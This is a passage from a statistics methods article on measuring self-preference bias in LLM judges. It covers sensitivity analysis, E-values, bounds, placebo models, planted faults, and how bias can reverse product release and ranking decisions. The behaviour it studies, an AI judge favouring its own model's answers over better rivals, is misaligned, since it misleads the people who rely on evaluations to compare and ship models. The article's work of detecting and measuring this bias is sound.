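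Length is one of the features through which authorship can affect a verdict, so the last result could be useful for studying self-preference. If a judge favoured its own answers only because they were long, removing the length direction should also remove the preference. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not test this, but they found that removing the direction left the judges' overall agreement with people unchanged, so getting rid of one bias didn't make the verdicts more accurate.

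### An internal mediator is not quality

A judge's activations carry everything in a text that affects its verdict. Patching the entire final layer at the last position would therefore give an indirect effect of 100 percent of the total effect for any judge, fair or unfair. In the worked example, the entire gap of 0.16 would pass through that layer, although only 0.06 or 0.08 of it comes from better answers.

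Choosing a component that seems to represent quality doesn't solve the problem, although such components may well exist. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested judges on a set of questions designed to make the worse answer look better. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 46 percent of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 85 percent. The classifier still reached 69 percent after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was better that the verdicts did not reflect.

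But as Mukherjee and Sitaram point out, a judge doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract. Even if it does, it is using its own estimate of quality, which can be wrong. If a judge overrates its own bad answers because its activations represent them as good, patching that representation into another run would carry over the mistake. Researchers would then count this bias as an effect through quality, although the answer's actual quality had not changed.

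A better approach is to control for quality with a measure independent of the judge, then examine the judge's internal components. For example, a judge might favour its own answers by 0.10 in pairs that are equally good by a reliable outside measure. If patching one component reduced that gap to 0.04, then 0.06 of the bias would run through that component, and none of that 0.06 would be due to the judge's answers being better.

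## Sensitivity analysis: how large a violation would change the conclusion

No test can prove that a quality measure is fully independent of the judge, or that nothing unrecorded affects both quality and verdict. Researchers can instead use sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly one of these assumptions would have to fail to overturn a finding, and then decide whether a failure that large is plausible.

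### The quality gap that remains

Suppose a study reports a direct effect of authorship, but the answers it treated as equally good still differ in quality. The resulting error is roughly

error ≈ slope × remaining quality gap

The slope is how much the judge's approval rate rises from bad answers to good ones. The gap is how much more often the judge's own answers are good than the other author's, among answers with the same reference score.

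In the original worked example, the slope is 0.30 for the judge's own answers and 0.40 for the other author's. To explain away the direct effect of 0.10, the unmeasured gap in quality between the two authors would have to be 0.25 (0.10/0.40) to 0.33 (0.10/0.30), which is larger than the measured gap of 0.20.

This is too reassuring if the slopes come from a noisy reference. Mislabelling mixes good answers with bad ones, so the judge looks less responsive to quality than it is. The table compares the worked example with an unbiased judge that approves 78 percent of good answers and 22 percent of bad ones, whoever wrote them. In the unbiased case, the reference labels 85 percent of answers correctly, and 78 percent of the answers by the judge's model are actually good, against 50 percent for the other author.

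| | Biased judge, exact labels | Unbiased judge, labels 85% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers labelled good | 70% | 70% |
| Other author's answers labelled good | 50% | 50% |
| Approval of own answers labelled good | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Approval of own answers labelled bad | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Approval of other author's answers labelled good | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Approval of other author's answers labelled bad | 0.30 | 0.30 |
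| Estimated direct effect | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| True direct effect | 0.10 | 0 |

A sample of 500 questions is too small to distinguish these columns. The remaining gap in the second case is only about 0.17, because the judge's true slope is 0.57. The calculation therefore needs a slope for true quality, which the observed table may not provide.

Some findings would take a much larger violation to overturn. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge in the matching study by Yang and colleagues, favored its own answer in about 85 percent of its consistent choices, assuming it was as consistent on pairs that included its own answer as on other pairs. Quality alone could explain this only if there were a hidden quality gap of roughly 2.5 points between the matched answers, ten times the matching threshold.

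### A correlation between errors

Imai and colleagues express the possible failure as a correlation. Let V be the verdict, Q the measured quality, and A equal 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for the other author's. Their method uses three regressions:

- V = α₁ + β₁A + ε₁
- Q = α₂ + β₂A + ε₂
- V = α₃ + β₃A + γQ + ε₃

β₁ is the total effect, β₂ the quality gap, β₃ the direct effect and γ the slope of verdict on quality. The errors ε contain everything the regressions leave out. If something unrecorded affects both quality and verdict, ε₂ and ε₃ will generally be correlated. Sequential ignorability implies that this correlation, ρ, is zero.

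The data contain no information about ρ, so researchers try a range of values. For each one,

indirect effect = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ is the correlation between the two errors. All three can be estimated. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = ρ̃. The direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect.

In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, the estimated indirect effect was −0.51 points on a seven-point scale of tolerance, and it would reach zero at a correlation (ρ) of −0.68. A confounder would have to explain, for example, 68 percent of the leftover variation in both the mediator and the outcome and push them in opposite directions, which conservatism, the likely confounder, probably doesn't do. Other findings are much more fragile. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related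 Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors work, the estimated indirect effects crossed zero at a correlation of only about 0.10.

Here are the results for the worked example, with equal numbers of answers from both authors:

| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| −0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |

(The direct effect at ρ = 0 is 0.09 instead of 0.10 because the regression uses one slope for both authors.)

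For an LLM judge, random error in the reference score makes ρ negative, because an answer whose score is too high by chance gets a lower verdict than the score predicts. In this example, ρ = −0.42 corresponds to a reliability of 0.44. A reliability that low is not implausible, since the earlier rough estimate for the average of three human raters was 0.54. Even at 0.54, the direct effect would be only 0.03.

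A positive ρ can arise when the judge and the reference both favor the same trait, such as length. It can also arise when models write well about certain topics and the judge gives higher scores to every answer on those topics. In both cases, the usual estimate of the direct effect is too low.

The method doesn't detect the confounding by competence in the earlier example of easy and hard questions. The two authors' answers were equally good on average, so β₂ was zero. The formula gives an indirect effect of zero and a direct effect of 0.16 at every value of ρ, although the judge was unbiased. The linear model assumes that quality has the same effect on every question, which isn't true for this judge. Imai and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't cover confounders that the treatment affects, which here include the stylistic trace.

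### Confounding that differs by author and quality

*Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) offers a more flexible method. Applied to a judge, it uses a function t(author, q) that compares the questions where that author's answer has quality q with the questions where it doesn't. The function equals the rate at which the judge would approve its own answers of quality q on the first group of questions, minus that rate on the second.

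The correction replaces the judge's average verdict in the mediation formula with

E[Y | own, q] − t(own, q) × P(not q | own) + t(other, q) × P(not q | other)

where P(not q | author) is the share of that author's answers with a different quality. Nobody observes t, so researchers repeat the calculation for several plausible versions. Setting t to zero gives the ordinary estimate.

In the competence example, the judge would approve a good answer of its own on 86 percent of the questions its model answers well, but on only 54 percent of those it answers badly. The difference, t(own, good), is 0.32, and the same calculation for bad answers also gives 0.32. With these values and t(other, q) set to zero, the method gives a corrected direct effect of zero, as it should.

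In the original worked example, setting t(own, good) and t(own, bad) to the same value t lowers the direct effect from 0.10 to 0.10 − t/2, which reaches zero at t = 0.20. A weaker form of the pattern in the competence example would therefore explain the whole finding, so the 0.10 estimate looks much less secure than it did in the first calculation.

The function can also represent a failure of cross-world independence. In the example where the other author was poor at tables, t(other, bad) was 0.24, and entering that value raises the direct effect from 0.10 to the correct 0.16. But this flexibility requires researchers to choose several numbers instead of one. The method also requires a finite number of quality levels and a correct model of how often each author reaches them.

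### E-values

An E-value summarises how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The mediation version rests on a bound by Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*. It describes the confounder with two ratios, each taken at its largest value over the quality levels:

- a: how many times as likely a favourable verdict on the judge's own answers is at the confounder's most favourable level as at its least favourable
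- b: how many times as common some level of the confounder is among the judge's own answers as among the other author's answers of the same quality

If R is the estimated direct effect as a ratio of approval rates, the true ratio is at least R divided by ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a equal to b and solving for the value that brings the bound down to 1 gives

E-value = R + √(R(R − 1))

Ding and VanderWeele apply this to a study of genetic variants and lung cancer, with smoking as the mediator. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72, which gives an E-value of 2.83. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.34, gives an E-value of 2.02.

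In the worked example, R is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 and the E-value is 1.69. One of the two ratios can be below 1.69 if the other is high enough. If a is 5, b needs to be only about 1.26. In the competence example, b is 1.8 and a is 5, because the judge approves 50 percent of bad answers on hard questions and 10 percent on easy ones. A confounder that strong could more than account for an R of 1.2.

Published E-values can obscure the trade-off between a confounder's two associations. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, reports that a confounder with risk ratios of 1.92 for both the mediators and health could explain away an indirect effect among women, "but weaker confounding could not". This holds only if neither ratio is above 1.92, because a larger ratio for one could make up for a smaller ratio for the other.

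E-values suit yes-or-no verdicts best, but even then they depend on whether the researcher counts favourable verdicts or rejections. The judge in the worked example would reject 40 percent of its own answers if they matched the other author's in quality, compared with 50 percent of the other author's. Counting rejections gives a ratio of 1.25 and an E-value of 1.81. If a study reports an odds ratio and favourable verdicts are common, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the square root of the odds ratio as R. The odds ratio here is 1.5, and its square root, 1.22, is close to the true ratio of favourable verdicts, 1.2.

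For comparisons of existing texts, Lin and colleagues propose a robustness value, which is the estimated effect divided by σν, where σ² is their measure of fidelity and ν² their measure of overlap. It shows how much explanatory power the text summary can lose before the estimate might have the wrong sign. In the worked example, the estimated effect is 0.10 and σ is about 0.46. With good overlap (ν² = 4), the robustness value is 0.10/(0.46 × 2) = 0.11. If a detailed summary nearly reveals the author and ν² rises to 34, the value falls to 0.04.

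### Bounds when both authors answer every question

In the worked example, dropping only the assumption of cross-world independence gave the earlier bounds of −0.25 to 0.45. Allowing for unmeasured confounding as well widens them to −0.475 to 0.50, which rules out almost nothing. Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate with both ranges. Andrews and Didelez also consider it good practice to report bounds, because wide ones show how much an estimate depends on its assumptions.

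With language models, researchers can narrow the range because both authors answer the same questions. When the two answers to a question are equally good, the judge's verdict on its own answer is also the verdict it would give that answer at the other author's quality. That second verdict is unknown only for questions where the answers differ in quality.

Suppose the other author's good answers all fall on questions that the judge's model also answers well. Then both answers are good on 50 percent of questions and both are bad on 30 percent. If the usual approval rates hold in these groups, 0.75 for good answers and 0.45 for bad ones, the groups contribute 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.51 to the judge's approval rate at the other author's quality. The remaining 20 percent could contribute from 0 to 0.20. The direct effect therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.21, which excludes zero without any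 assumption about confounding.

If one author's success on a question is unrelated to the other's, their answers differ in quality on half of the questions, and the range is −0.17 to 0.33. Both calculations require accurate quality labels.

### Matching the method to the verdict

| Verdict | Suitable methods | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | E-values, bounds, the function t | E-values differ for passes and failures |
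| Choice between two answers | The same, with an unbiased win rate of 0.5 as the baseline | Ties and order effects need consistent treatment |
| Score on a bounded scale | Remaining gap, error correlation, the function t | The linear model can imply impossible scores |
| Full ranking | Remaining gap in places, or pairwise choices taken from the ranking | One answer can't rise without another falling |

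Bounds also work for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. E-values are a poor choice for scores because they depend on the ratio of the averages, which changes when the zero point moves. Averages of 8.5 and 8.0 have a ratio of 1.06, but the ratio is 1.5 if the researcher counts from 7 because the judge never scores lower.

The limits of a scale can also help researchers rule out some values of ρ. In the worked example, any ρ below about −0.56 would mean that improving an answer from bad to good raised its chance of approval by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

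### Checks on a judge that researchers can query

The methods described so far come from fields where experiments often can't be repeated. Researchers can query an LLM judge as often as they like, so they can measure some of the quantities that epidemiologists have to guess.

A placebo test repeats the whole analysis with an unrelated model in place of the judge's own. The placebo model should be about as good as the judge's, because the error from a noisy reference grows with the quality gap. In the table at the start of this section, such a placebo would show a false direct effect of 0.095 with the unbiased judge, and none with a judge that favours only itself. With 19 placebo models, the judge's own model has a one in 20 chance of showing the largest direct effect if the judge treats all 20 alike.

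A null result for the placebos doesn't rule out confounding by competence, because the judge tends to miss the errors its own model makes, but not necessarily those a placebo makes. A large result isn't always an error either, since the judge may prefer the placebo's style.

If replacing the reference judge with one from another model family changes the estimated direct effect from 0.10 to 0.03, the finding depends on the choice of reference judge. Even if the estimate stays the same, the two judges may still share a preference.

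A second reference is more useful for measuring the remaining gap. The researcher matches answers with one reference and scores the matched pairs with the other. If the two references' errors are independent of each other and of the author, any average difference in these scores points to a real difference in quality. With yes-or-no labels, errors in the second reference shrink this difference. In the unbiased case above, a second reference that is also right 85 percent of the time would show about 12 points instead of 17.

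Narrower matching thresholds can't remove errors in the scores, so the researcher should also vary the amount of noise, for example by matching on the average of one, two and then four references. If the estimated bias keeps falling as references are added, some of it probably comes from noise. A researcher with only one reference can deliberately corrupt more and more of its labels and see how fast the estimate changes.

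**Planted quality differences.** The researcher takes a good answer and introduces a known fault, such as a wrong dose or a missing step. The drop in the approval rate measures the slope of approval on quality without a reference score or confounding by the question.

Planting faults in each judge's own good answers could separate the two judges that produced nearly identical tables. The biased judge's approval rate should fall from 75 to 45 percent, and the unbiased judge's from 78 to 22 percent. Planted faults can also supply the missing verdicts in the bounds, by showing how the judge treats its own bad answers to questions it normally answers well. The main danger is that artificial faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the slope look too steep. Faults copied from other models' real mistakes are therefore better than invented ones.

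### When bias would reverse a decision

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines how judge errors affect decisions to release a new version of an AI product. In one example, a change raises the share of good outputs by 2.0 percentage points, to 65 percent. The judge passes 90 percent of good outputs and fails 95 percent of bad ones.

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) × 2.0 = 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. If the judge instead passes 87 percent of the new version's good outputs, rather than 90, this lowers the new version's measured score by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, and the gain becomes a loss of 0.25. A difference of about 2.6 points in the judge's pass rate for good outputs would be enough to erase the gain. Testing more tasks would reduce random error but not this bias. Schultzberg cites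 self-preference as one documented cause of such differences.

The same reasoning applies to rankings. A judge will place its own model above a better rival if

direct effect > slope × true quality gap

In the worked example, the direct effect at the judge's own quality is 0.08, and the judge's slope for other authors' answers is 0.40. The bias is therefore equivalent to a quality difference of 0.08/0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The judge's own model gives good answers 70 percent of the time, and the judge approves 66 percent of all its answers. A rival would have to give good answers 90 percent of the time to be approved as often (0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66). Any rival that gives good answers between 70 and 90 percent of the time is better than the judge's model but ranks below it. For a judge with a slope of 0.80, the same direct effect would be equivalent to only 10 points.

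A statistically significant bias may therefore leave a ranking unchanged. The original rival, with 50 percent good answers, belongs below the judge's model with or without the correction. But even the small biases that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured could reverse the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Schultzberg suggests using human labels on outputs from both versions to estimate or bound the difference in the judge's accuracy. The number of labels needed depends on how close the decision is. Detecting a 2.6-point difference in the pass rate for good outputs at about two standard errors would take roughly 1,100 good outputs from each version, or about 1,600 labelled outputs per version if 65 percent are good. Detecting the 15-point difference between authors on bad answers in the worked example would take only about 80 bad answers from each author.
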